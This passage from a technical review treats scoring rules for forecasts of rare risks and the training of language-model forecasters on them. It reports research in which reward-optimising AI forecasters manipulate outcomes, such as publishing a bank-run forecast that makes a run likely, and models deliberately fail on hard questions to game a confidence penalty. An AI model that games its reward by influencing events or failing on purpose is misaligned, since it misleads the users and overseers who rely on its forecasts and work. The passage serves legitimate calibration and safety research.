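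The distortion is much smaller for events that only affect the risk of extinction. The post's example is a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which would interrupt the supply of advanced chips. If an invasion cut that year's extinction risk from 3% to 0.2%, a contract that would otherwise be worth 9 cents would be worth about 9.3 cents. Another post, *futarchy xrisks and near misses*, points out that markets might survive some existential disasters, or last for a while before the end, so *s* need not be zero. An accident that killed 51 people would be very unlikely to prevent forecasts from being scored, but it might bankrupt the company that had promised to pay the forecasters.

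If the scorer knows *s*, dividing the penalty for a "yes" by *s* makes honest reporting the best strategy again. With *s* at 0.1, the penalty would be ten times its usual size whenever it could be applied. This can't work when *s* is zero, and a wrong estimate of *s* distorts the report by about the same factor.

Sempere and Lawsen describe the opposite distortion, in which the "no" goes unscored. One forecaster was answering a question about an antitrust lawsuit that could resolve "yes" soon but would take years to resolve "no". The forecaster expected many points for a "yes" and wrote that by the time a "no" came, "I wouldn't care". If a distant "no" counts for only a tenth as much as a "yes", a forecaster who believes the probability is 1% does best by reporting about 9%.

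The site Good Judgment Open had built a similar fault into its scoring, which averaged the Brier penalty over the time a question stayed open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening two weeks from now, and otherwise the question runs for a year. A forecast for the first two weeks counts in full if the event happens, but for only 2/52 of the score if it doesn't. The best report is 74%. For a belief of 1% that concerns only the first day of a two-year question, the same calculation gives 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen print 99.86%, apparently because of a slip in applying their formula.)

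Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest reciprocal scoring for forecasts of events that nobody can score. Two teams of forecasters with good records each predict the median of the other team's answers, so they can be scored within days. If each team expects the other to work hard and report honestly, its best prediction of the other's median is its own best estimate of the risk. But if each expects the other to say zero, zero is the best answer for both. To prevent this, Karger and colleagues would recruit people who value their reputation for accuracy, keep team membership anonymous and monitor the discussions. They admit that two teams may agree because they share a misconception.

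The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions, so its forecasts of extinction by 2100 came from people rewarded for predicting one another's forecasts.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

The user in the earlier example pays for a $100,000 precaution if the chance of an accident is above one in 10,000. Suppose the chance is 0.1% without the precaution and zero with it. No report can be accurate once the user has acted on it, because any report above one in 10,000 leads the user to take the precaution, which makes the chance zero, and any other report leaves the chance at 0.1%. The forecaster gets the best score by reporting just over one in 10,000. The user then takes the precaution, and the forecaster receives a penalty of only 0.0001 nats. This is good for the user, but the report understates the original danger tenfold.

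Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) analyse this problem in general in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They write *f*(*p*) for the probability of the event after the forecaster has reported *p*. A report is honest if *f*(*p*) = *p*, which makes it a fixed point of *f*. In their main example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. With the *f* they chose, the honest reports are 10%, 60% and 90%, because publishing any one of them makes a run that likely.

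None of these gets the best logarithmic score. A report of 10% or 90% has an expected penalty of 0.325 nats. A report of 97% makes the chance of a run 94% and has an expected penalty of 0.252 nats, the lowest available. An AI that minimised its expected penalty would therefore make a bank run likely, even though an honest report of 10% would have left the bank with a 90% chance of avoiding one.

Near an honest report, a small misstatement normally costs almost nothing. But if it also moves the event's probability, it changes how predictable the outcome is. At a fixed point, the slope of the expected penalty is

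*f*′(*p*) × ln((1 − *p*)/*p*),

where *f*′ measures how strongly the report influences the event. The slope is zero only if the report has no influence there or the probability is exactly 50%. Everywhere else, the forecaster gains by moving the report a little. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, for influences drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best report is almost never honest under any smooth, strictly proper score.

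They also proved a bound on the gap between the best report and the probability it brings about. For a yes-or-no event, the gap is at most the size of *f*′ multiplied by *p*(1 − *p*)|ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)| under the logarithmic score, or by |*p* − ½| under the Brier score. When *p* is near zero, the first multiplier is close to zero and the second is about one half, so the logarithmic score has a much smaller bound for rare events.

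For example, suppose the honest report is 0.1%, and each percentage point added to the report raises the real chance by a tenth of a point. The best report under the logarithmic score is then 0.055%, which makes the real chance 0.095%. Under the Brier score, the best report is zero, which makes the real chance 0.09%. Zero would still be the best Brier report if the influence were a fiftieth as large.

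If a report's influence on a yes-or-no event has a known limit, a proper score can be designed to make the gap between the report and the resulting probability as small as one likes. But it must treat the same error very differently at different probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying an expert a few cents for accuracy near one half and millions of dollars near two thirds. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can guarantee an arbitrarily small gap. They simulated 948 random cases with five outcomes under the Brier score and found an average distance of 0.10 between the report and the resulting probabilities, roughly equivalent to being seven percentage points too high on one outcome and seven too low on another.

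The gain a forecaster could get from influencing a rare disaster is limited because the outcome is already quite predictable. If the disaster has a 0.1% chance, making the outcome certain would reduce the forecaster's average penalty by 0.0079 nats. However, the forecaster would earn the same reward for making the disaster certain as for preventing it, so one with enough influence could not be trusted based on its score alone.

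Oesterheld and colleagues found that the problem goes away if the forecaster treats the event's probability as given and only adjusts its report to match. Under suitable conditions, repeating this adjustment leads to an honest report that the forecaster did not choose for its predictability. Prediction markets also produce nearly honest reports if each trader is too small to move the price much. Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) constructs a simple class of scores that removes the incentive to manipulate the outcome in a particular model of yes-or-no forecasts. Other researchers propose having an AI predict what would happen if nobody read its forecast, but scoring such forecasts requires leaving some of them unread.

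A related problem arises when a company asks for the risk under each of two plans and adopts the one with the lower forecast risk. Nobody learns what would have happened under the rejected plan, so a forecaster can exaggerate its risk without penalty. One proposal is to choose between the plans partly at random, so that either forecast might be scored, but few companies would agree to this if one plan could kill people.

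### Fear of large losses and a stake in the decision

A proper score makes honesty best on average, but some forecasters care more about avoiding one very large penalty. Suppose each additional nat hurts a forecaster by a constant factor *k* more than the one before. The best report then has the odds

(*q*/(1 − *q*)) raised to the power 1/(1 + ln *k*).

If a forecaster minds each additional nat of loss about 10% more than the last, and believes an event has a 0.1% chance, they should report 0.19%. If they mind each nat twice as much as the last, they should report 1.7%. The relative distortion is larger for rarer events. For a belief of one in a million, the same two forecasters should report 3.5 in a million and about 290 in a million.

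A forecaster that can't pay a large penalty has the opposite incentive. The limit on its losses works like the floor in the previous section, so it does better by reporting zero if the risk is small enough. An insurer that could go bankrupt and a contractor who can lose only a fee are examples.

Witkowski and colleagues' lottery removes the effect of attitudes to risk, because everyone prefers a higher chance of the prize to a lower one. Earlier researchers used lotteries this way with single forecasters. But the chance of winning must lie between 0 and 1, so the logarithmic score again needs a limit.

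Lotteries don't remove the incentive to misreport when a forecaster benefits from the decision. Suppose a developer may release an AI system only if its forecaster puts the yearly risk of an accident at 0.01% or less, and the forecaster believes it is 0.1%. Reporting 0.01% raises the expected penalty by 0.0014 nats. If the release is worth $1 million to the forecaster, honesty is the better choice only if the penalty is more than about $700 million per nat. At that rate, an accident would cost even an honest forecaster almost $5 billion. It would be far easier to choose a forecaster who has no stake in the release.

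Karger and colleagues describe one reason to exaggerate forecasts of existential risks, which is that underestimating these risks is much worse than overestimating them. On this view, scores should favour high forecasts. They reply that this would damage forecasters' credibility, and that the unequal harms should be weighed when deciding how to act on a forecast. If policymakers ignore every risk below 1%, Karger and colleagues would rather teach them to take smaller risks seriously than raise the forecast to 1%.

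## What happens when a model is trained on the logarithmic score?

Developers can also use a score to train a language model to forecast. They give the model questions whose answers they know and it does not, score its forecasts, and adjust it to make forecasts like the better-scoring ones more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, which developers also use to train models in mathematics and programming. If training works as intended, it favours the forecasts that score best on average, whether or not the model has beliefs or cares about its score.

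### Learning from resolved questions

Most of the studies below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. The model writes several forecasts for the same question, each with its own reasoning. The software subtracts each forecast's penalty from the group's average penalty to get the forecast's "advantage", which is positive if the forecast did better than average. It then makes the model more likely to write the reasoning and forecasts that had positive advantages and less likely to write the others, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

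Suppose a model writes four forecasts for an event with a true chance of 10%. The table gives their advantages under the logarithmic score.

| Forecast | Advantage if the event happens (nats) | Advantage if it does not (nats) | Average advantage (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1.04 | 0.17 | 0.050 |
| 10% | −0.35 | 0.12 | 0.071 |
| 20% | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.034 |
| 40% | 1.04 | −0.29 | −0.155 |

Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening, and a model could forecast 5%, 10% or 40%. On a single question, training favours 40% if the event happens and 5% if it doesn't. The correct forecast, 10%, scores best only over many similar questions.

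Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested how much this randomness interferes with learning. Levy took school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75, treated each answer as a percentage chance, and rewarded a small model according to a random "yes" or "no" drawn with that chance. In two runs that differed only in the random draws, one model ended up closer to a model trained on the exact answers, and the other to a model rewarded only for using the right format.

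Luck matters even more when events are rare. If a training set had 7,000 questions about events with a 0.1% chance, about seven would happen, but anything from four to ten, a frequency of 0.06% to 0.14%, would be unremarkable. The model would also have to learn which events were more dangerous than others from only those few cases.

To fix this, Levy replaced the outcomes with Polymarket prices. If the price implies a probability *m*, the forecast receives the penalty it would get on average if the event's probability were *m*. When *m* is 0.1%, a forecast of 0.01% receives a penalty 0.0014 nats higher than a forecast of 0.1% on every question. With outcomes, its penalty would be 0.0009 nats lower on nearly all questions and 2.3 nats higher on a few. After training on 512 heavily traded questions, a model with 1.5 billion parameters matched market prices better than Anthropic's much larger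 Claude Sonnet 3.5.

However, that result measures agreement with the market, and a model trained this way also learns the market's mistakes. The method needs good probabilities in advance, which nobody has for most AI accidents.

### Five scores compared

Turtel and colleagues used real outcomes to train five copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, each on a different strictly proper score. The scores were the logarithmic score, the Brier score, the spherical score and two beta scores (one with α = 2 and β = 8, the other with α = β = 8). Each copy had the same data, number of training steps and other settings. The model wrote eight forecasts for every question.

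The 7,076 training questions and 965 test questions came from news events between July 2024 and January 2026. One was whether the March 2026 report would show a yearly rise of at least 4% in US consumer prices. The researchers gave the model only news from before the forecast date, which was 7 to 90 days before the answer. In the test, they scored all five of each model's forecasts per question.

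In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, using ten bins. Discrimination is the chance that an event that happened received a higher probability than one that didn't. Higher is better, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Training score | Logarithmic penalty (nats) | Brier penalty | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
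| None (original model) | 0.5585 | 0.1861 | 0.1099 | 0.7248 |
| Logarithmic | 0.5132 | 0.1653 | 0.0434 | 0.7407 |
| Brier | 0.5185 | 0.1648 | 0.0568 | 0.7511 |
| Spherical | 0.5273 | 0.1680 | 0.0538 | 0.7353 |
| Beta (2, 8) | 0.5223 | 0.1677 | 0.0449 | 0.7372 |
| Beta (8, 8) | 0.5536 | 0.1731 | 0.0954 | 0.7366 |

The log-trained model had the best logarithmic score and calibration error, and the Brier-trained model had the best Brier score and discrimination. A forecaster who assigned every test question a probability of 28.5%, the overall frequency, would average 0.598 nats. The original model beat that by 0.039 nats and the log-trained model by 0.084, so training on the logarithmic score roughly doubled the improvement over the base rate.

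Training the model mattered much more than the choice between the logarithmic and Brier scores. Training on the logarithmic score lowered the Brier penalty by 0.021, with a 95% interval of 0.012 to 0.030. The model trained on the logarithmic score and the one trained on the Brier score differed by only 0.0005.

The models' order also depended on whether the researchers used a single forecast per question or the median of five. With a single forecast, the log-trained model came third on the logarithmic score, with a penalty of 0.5170 nats, behind the Beta (2, 8) model at 0.5149 and the Brier-trained model at 0.5160. With the median, the Brier-trained model led on both scores, and its logarithmic penalty was 0.5029 against 0.5050.

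Taking the median helped the Brier-trained model about twice as much as the log-trained model, which suggests that the Brier-trained model's individual forecasts varied more at random. A statistical breakdown of the errors is consistent with this. Turtel and colleagues estimated that log training gained more by reducing random variation, while Brier training gained more by making forecasts reflect information about the outcome. The Brier-trained model might therefore suit someone who can run several forecasts per question, and the log-trained model someone who will act on only one.

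Training results vary by chance, so the researchers repeated the logarithmic and Brier runs with three random seeds each. On average, log training did slightly better on the logarithmic penalty (0.5126 against 0.5242), the Brier penalty (0.1651 against 0.1662) and calibration error (0.043 against 0.066), while discrimination was identical. But the log-trained runs had calibration errors of 0.034, 0.031 and 0.063, and the last is no better than a typical Brier-trained run. Three seeds are too few to establish a small advantage. The two methods' different patterns of error did persist across the runs.

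These results are reassuring about ordinary news questions but weak evidence about rare disasters. More than a quarter of the test events happened. Because the researchers clipped reports at 0.1%, training also could not teach the model to tell one in 2,000 from one in a million. The Beta (2, 8) score emphasises low probabilities, but not very low ones. Its weight peaks at 12.5% and falls to zero at a probability of zero. Only 0.3% of its weight lies below 1%, compared with 1% for the Brier score.

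### When the model also chooses the answer

Other researchers train models to answer a question and state their confidence. The usual reward for reasoning tasks is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages guessing and doesn't reward expressing doubt. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) keeps this reward but subtracts a Brier penalty for the stated confidence. It also shows that the logarithmic score can fail when used in place of the Brier penalty.

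Suppose a model has a chance *c* of answering correctly and honestly reports *c* as its confidence. With a logarithmic penalty, its expected reward is *c* minus the entropy of *c*. If the model instead gives an answer that is certainly wrong and states zero confidence, its reward is zero, because it gets no bonus for correctness and no penalty for its forecast.

| Chance of a correct answer | Expected reward with the logarithmic penalty | Expected reward with the Brier penalty |
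|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.225 | 0.010 |
| 25% | −0.312 | 0.063 |
| 50% | −0.193 | 0.250 |
| 65% | 0.003 | 0.423 |
| 90% | 0.575 | 0.810 |

With the logarithmic penalty, a model gets a higher expected reward by failing deliberately than by trying whenever its chance of success is below about 65%. Improving can also lower the expected reward, for example when the chance of success rises from 10% to 25%. With the Brier penalty, the expected reward is *c* − *c*(1 − *c*) = *c*², where *c* is the chance of success, so it always rises with *c*.

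A larger bonus for correct answers helps but does not remove the problem. Damani and colleagues proved that no finite bonus is enough for every *c*, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. With a bonus of 10, the model still earns a higher expected reward by failing deliberately on questions where it has less than about a 1 in 8,000 chance of being right.

In experiments with the Brier penalty, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to answer questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. It was about as accurate as a model trained only for correctness (62.1% versus 63.0%), and its calibration error was much lower (0.03 versus 0.37). On mathematics, the calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

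Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, tested whether models would learn to fail, a behaviour they call confidence reward hacking. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the logarithmic or Brier penalty alone, with no bonus for correctness, its accuracy fell almost to zero on every dataset. The next table shows the results with a correctness bonus of 1, on a set of reading questions from which the researchers had removed some of the evidence.

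| Reward | Accuracy on easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Correctness and logarithmic penalty | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| Correctness and double Brier penalty | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Correctness and reduced logarithmic penalty | 63% | 42% | 21% |

Doubling the Brier penalty rewards a model for failing deliberately when its chance of success is below 50%. As expected, accuracy fell by the largest proportion on the hard questions. Some of the models trained on rewards of this kind answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. Adding the full logarithmic penalty reduced accuracy on the hard questions only from 32% to 27% on one set of mathematics problems, but it reduced accuracy to almost nothing at every difficulty level on another. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when accuracy collapses.

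The reduced penalty in the last row is the logarithmic penalty divided by ln 202 (about 5.3). This is equivalent to keeping the full penalty and adding a bonus of 5.3 for a correct answer. In theory, this removes the incentive to fail only if stated confidence can't go below 1/203 (about 0.5%), so Tan and colleagues suggest clipping it there.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same kind of reward by averaging over users who want an answer only if its chance of being right exceeds some threshold. If the thresholds are spread evenly, the result is the correctness bonus with the Brier penalty. If they are weighted as in the logarithmic score, leaving out those below ε and above 1 − ε, the result is a clipped logarithmic penalty with a correctness bonus of ln((1 − ε)/ε). This is the smallest bonus that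 ensures a better chance of being right never lowers the expected reward, and it grows by about 2.3 nats each time ε is divided by ten.

Wu and colleagues first gave the model a different confidence threshold for each question and rewarded it for abstaining when its confidence was below that threshold. The threshold hardly affected when the model abstained. The model did better when it stated a confidence and the reward was averaged over all the thresholds.

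A forecaster of outside events has no such incentive to answer badly, because a bad answer does not make an earthquake or an election more predictable. An AI agent that forecasts its own rare failures has no incentive to fail deliberately either. If its work succeeds 99.9% of the time and success earns a bonus of 1, an honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.991 after the logarithmic penalty, while deliberate failure earns zero. The incentive arises on hard tasks at which the model usually fails.

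Models can also be trained without reinforcement learning. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calculated the Brier penalty for each confidence figure from 0 to 100, weighted each penalty by the probability the model assigned to that figure, and adjusted the model to reduce the weighted average. This avoids the randomness of drawing sample forecasts. Averaged over five datasets, calibration error fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for a Llama model, from 0.38 to 0.29 for a Qwen model and from 0.44 to 0.19 for a Ministral model.

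However, whole percentages are too coarse for rare events. Under the Brier score, the best choice is the nearest whole percentage, so a model that is right once in 1,000 times should report 0%, which implies that being right is impossible. Under the logarithmic score, it should report 1%, ten times the true chance, because reporting 0% risks an infinite penalty.

### How GRPO can teach the wrong probability

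Standard GRPO adds a step called standardisation to the method described above. After subtracting each penalty from the group's average, the software divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's penalties, so that every question produces advantages of about the same size. Turtel and colleagues, Damani and colleagues, and Tan and colleagues all left this step out.

In the example with four forecasts, standardisation makes training favour the forecast of 5% over the correct forecast of 10%. The average advantage becomes 0.73 for the forecast of 5% and 0.55 for the correct one.

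The distortion is worse for rare events. Suppose an accident has a 0.1% chance, and half of a group's forecasts are 0.1% and the other half 0.01%. Without standardisation, a question on which the accident happens pushes the model towards 0.1% about 2,560 times as hard as a question without an accident pushes it towards 0.01%. That outweighs the 999 questions without an accident for each one with an accident. With standardisation, every question pushes equally hard, because each half of the group is always one standard deviation from the average. The 999 questions without an accident then outweigh the one with an accident, and the model learns to report 0.01%.

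Ye and colleagues derived a general formula for what standardised training teaches when groups are large. Let σ₁ be the standard deviation of the group's penalties if the event happens, and σ₀ the standard deviation if it does not. Training then treats each "yes" as if it counted 1/σ₁ times and each "no" as if it counted 1/σ₀ times. Ignoring a tiny constant that the software adds to avoid dividing by zero, the probability being taught, *r*, has the odds

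*r*/(1 − *r*) = *q*/(1 − *q*) × σ₀/σ₁.

For a yes-or-no event, one can go further. Take any smooth, strictly proper score, and let *L*₁(*p*) and *L*₀(*p*) be its penalties for a "yes" and a "no". Suppose the model's reports cluster closely around the honest value *q*. The spread of the penalties is then the spread of the reports multiplied by the steepness of the penalty at *q*, so σ₀/σ₁ is the ratio of the two slopes, ignoring their signs. Because honesty is the best policy, the slopes satisfy

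*q* *L*₁′(*q*) + (1 − *q*) *L*₀′(*q*) = 0.

As long as the slopes are not zero, their ratio must be *q*/(1 − *q*). Substituting this for σ₀/σ₁ gives

*r*/(1 − *r*) = (*q*/(1 − *q*))².

Standardisation therefore squares the odds. A probability of 50% stays the same, but 28.5% becomes about 14%, and one in 1,000 becomes about one in a million. Replacing the logarithmic score with the Brier score would not help, because the derivation holds for both scores.

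The error also compounds. If the reports now cluster around some other value *p*, then by the same argument the target's odds are the odds of *q* multiplied by the odds of *p*. Once a model reports one in a million for an event with a true chance of one in 1,000, the target is about one in a billion. Reports below 50% keep falling until something else stops them, such as the lowest number the format allows. This calculation assumes tightly clustered reports, and the distortion can be much smaller while a model's forecasts are still widely spread.

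Bereket and Leskovec had already observed this behaviour in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025). They trained a very simple model on 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own true frequency, and let it report any whole percentage from 1% to 99%. With standardisation and a logarithmic reward, the model came to report 1% for every category with a frequency below one half and 99% for every category with a frequency above one half. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without standardisation.

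They found the same problem when a language model with 4 billion parameters predicted whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error was 0.292 with standardisation and 0.036 without. Yes-or-no accuracy was almost the same, at 67% with standardisation and 68% without, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

Ye and colleagues tested standardisation on real forecasts by GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters. With a logarithmic reward, the average penalty was 2.13 nats with standardisation and 1.54 without, so the model trained without it gave the actual outcome about 1.8 times as much probability, on a geometric average. Training on the Brier score produced a similar gap, 2.01 nats against 1.52. With either reward, standardisation made no significant difference to how often the outcome the model rated most likely happened.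 It mostly harmed calibration, and the models trained with it were too confident.

Most of those questions had more than two possible outcomes, and the average was about eight. Ye and colleagues point out that with several outcomes, standardisation can also flatten a forecast or shift probability between outcomes. Their experiment therefore confirms that standardisation is harmful but does not test the squared odds for rare yes-or-no events.

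Leaving out standardisation restores the right incentive, but the model still needs examples of the event to learn from. Developers can include a larger share of them in the training set. For example, strong effects were naturally rare in the gene data, so Bereket and Leskovec selected equal numbers of strong and weak cases. A model trained on such a set learns the set's frequencies, so developers have to convert its forecasts before using them. If events make up 1% of real cases but half of the training cases, each event has 99 times the weight it should have relative to a non-event. Dividing the forecast's odds by 99 corrects this, so a forecast of 50% becomes 1%.

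Training software often shrinks unusually large updates to the model to keep training stable, which could bring the distortion back. In the example with reports of 0.1% and 0.01%, suppose this shrinking let a question with an accident affect the model only 100 times as much as a question without one, instead of 2,560 times. The 999 questions without accidents would again outweigh the one with an accident, and the model would learn the lower figure even though the score is strictly proper.

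## What can be tested when an event is too rare to wait for?

Most tests of AI forecasters use news questions whose answers are known within months. On those questions, the best AI systems now do about as well as the best people. This is weak evidence of how well they would estimate the probability of an accident with a 0.1% chance, so researchers have looked for ways to test small probabilities without waiting for disasters.

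### Where AI forecasters stand in 2026

Metaculus has a team of ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as its best bots. In summer 2026 the professionals beat a team of the top ten bots by an average of 0.26 points per question (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). A point is a hundredth of a nat, because Metaculus multiplies differences in the logarithmic score by 100. The table shows the professionals' lead in each comparison.

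| Season | Professionals' lead (points per question) | Same lead in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 | 0.113 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 | 0.089 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 | 0.177 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 | 0.200 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | 0.0125 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | 0.0026 |

The summer lead could easily be luck (two-sided p = 0.935), but that doesn't show that the teams were equally good. The p-value implies a standard error of about three points, so either team could really be ahead by six points, or 0.06 nats per question. Giving a 0.1% risk a probability of 0.01% worsens the score by 0.0014 nats on average, about a fortieth of that six-point margin.

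A single rare event could also have dominated the result. In the spring tournament, the two teams shared 99 questions. Suppose one of those questions had been about a freak accident, and the bots had given it a probability of 0.1% and the professionals 1%. If the accident had happened, the professionals' lead would have grown by 2.3 points, almost twice their actual lead. If it hadn't, their lead would have shrunk by 0.009 points.

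In practice the questions are more ordinary. Metaculus's typical examples are how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026 and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by 15 March. It says it prefers logarithmic scores partly because it wants to forecast "consequential tail events", but its lower limit of 0.1% on probabilities rules out the rarest of them.

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions concern data series such as share prices, and the other half come from prediction markets and similar platforms. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, and about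 0.15 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind.

The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that they worked under severe time pressure and not in teams. Good Judgment has a commercial interest, since it sells superforecasters' forecasts, but the objection is reasonable. The institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

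*The Copier Line* (Dominus, a pseudonym, 2026) compared 527 entries with the market prices that ForecastBench had shown to forecasters. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did demonstrably better after correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. A system that matches the superforecasters on this test therefore does about as well as people who had at most a small advantage over a published price.

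ForecastBench uses a difficulty-adjusted Brier score and displays it as a "Brier Index". *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, defines the index as 100 × (1 − √Brier score) and describes it as strictly proper. After a reader objected, the Forecasting Research Institute conceded that it is not. On a single question, the index falls linearly with the distance between the reported probability and the outcome, so, as shown earlier, a forecaster who believes the probability is below one half gets the best expected score by reporting zero. The rankings are unaffected because they follow the average Brier scores, and the incentive to misreport almost disappears over hundreds of questions.

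ForecastBench probably contains few questions about very rare events. The closest figure to a count is Dominus's finding that half the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 1, which includes events with a 4% chance as well as near-certainties. Even if 1,000 of the roughly 3,000 resolved market questions had been about events with a 0.1% chance, only about one of those events would have happened.

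Testing AI systems on questions about the past avoids the wait. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* describes a test with 1,907 questions that already have answers, which AI agents research using a frozen copy of the internet. However, such a test can only include disasters that have already happened, and choosing questions because a disaster followed would bring back the forecaster's dilemma.

### Rare outputs with a known probability

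Researchers can observe rare events in a language model by running it as many times as their computing power allows. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used this to build a test with known answers. They took three small models and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or fragments of computer code. The task was to estimate how often a random input would make the model produce a particular next token.

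To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The methods they tested could run the model only 65,536 times, so counting how often a token appeared would nearly always give zero. Even the reference figures are rough for the rarest tokens, since a one-in-a-billion output should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

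Importance sampling estimates the probability of a rare output by drawing inputs from a distribution that triggers it more often, then correcting for the change. Suppose one in 100 of these inputs triggers the output, and each triggering input is a million times as likely under the new distribution as under the original. Each hit then counts as one millionth, and the estimate is one in 100 million. The method fails if none of the sampled inputs triggers the output.

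Wu and Hilton's other approach needs no such input. One version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and splits each record into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the token. This assumes the two parts are independent, but the method guarantees only that they are uncorrelated. Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling did better overall and that both approaches beat simple counting.

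Parulekar and Liu added a method that breaks a rare event into likelier steps. It starts with a population of artificial internal states and measures how far each is from producing the target token. It keeps the closest, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. If it keeps a tenth each round and reaches the target after nine rounds, the estimate is one in a billion. The estimate depends on the assumptions made about unusual internal states. When Parulekar and Liu tuned the method, the loss was typically about five times as large with a bell curve as with a distribution that has more extreme values.

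The best method depended on how heavily the score penalised understatement. With an exponent of 1.5, which penalises overstatement and understatement equally, the new method beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition on two of the three models and tied on the third. With an exponent of 2, which penalises understatement more, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better because its estimates tend to be too high, especially for the rarest outputs. The logarithmic score has an exponent of 1, which penalises overstatement more, so it should favour the new method.

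A safety team that looked only at a ranking of methods could unknowingly pick one because of its bias. If a method's estimates were known to be three times too high, the team could divide them by three. But the bias of Quadratic Logit Decomposition varies with how rare the event is, and nobody can measure that bias when the event's true probability is unknown.

Estimates of exactly zero caused a different problem. Any measure that takes the logarithm of the estimate or divides by it has no finite value when the estimate is zero. These measures include the logarithmic score, the Itakura-Saito loss, and the squared difference between the logarithms of the estimate and the truth. One zero among 256 estimates makes a method's average infinite.

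An estimate of zero usually doesn't mean that an output is impossible. If a researcher runs a model 65,536 times and never sees a particular output, that output's probability could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 22,000. Wu and Hilton removed the zeros with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which can add information that a method's own estimates didn't contain. If a method always returned zero, the best-fitting formula would return the average of the true probabilities.

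In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance that a model would produce a rare output for a fixed prompt, where the randomness comes from how the model samples tokens. They altered the model's internal settings to make the output more common, then corrected for the alteration. They compared the estimates with reference figures for more than 300 events, with probabilities down to one in a billion. For events rarer than one in 10 million, each estimate for the small model GPT-2 took 128 samples, and 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth.

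Yang and colleagues chose that measure because an average error can hide rare, very large ones. Suppose an output has a one-in-a-million chance, and the altered model's samples reliably include half of the ways it can happen but include the other half in only one run out of 1,000. Then 999 runs give about half of the true probability, and the remaining run gives about 500 times the true probability. Someone who repeats the estimate 100 times will probably never see the large one and will think the method is reliable. A measure that covers 95% of runs is more stable, but it ignores the worst 5%.

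These experiments test methods for measuring a precisely defined event in a model that researchers can run at will. Forecasters of real accidents have no such model of the world, so good results in these experiments would not show good judgement about real accidents.

### Simulated empires and old epidemics

Simulations come closer to ordinary forecasting. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, had AI players compete in Freeciv, a strategy game about building empires. They froze each game, described it in words, and asked language models to forecast quantities such as an empire's treasury or population several turns later. For each quantity, the models gave five percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th.

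Merrill and colleagues scored these forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which applies the Brier score at every possible threshold and adds up the results:

∫ (*F*(*z*) − 1[*z* ≥ *y*])² d*z*,

where *F*(*z*) is the probability the forecaster gave to a value of *z* or less, *y* is the actual value, and the bracket is 1 if *z* is at least *y* and 0 otherwise. They also asked yes-or-no questions about the same games and used the ordinary Brier score for those. The table shows how the models' accuracy correlated with their general capability on standard tests. A positive number means that more capable models did better.

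| Forecast | Score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy game, shortest horizon | CRPS | +0.67 |
| Strategy game, longest horizon | CRPS | −0.42 |
| Strategy game, yes-or-no questions | Brier | +0.45 |
| Simulated epidemics | CRPS | −0.62 |
| Straight-line growth with similar crashes | CRPS | +0.61 |
| Measles, 2 weeks ahead | CRPS | +0.64 |
| Measles, 20 weeks ahead | CRPS | −0.41 |

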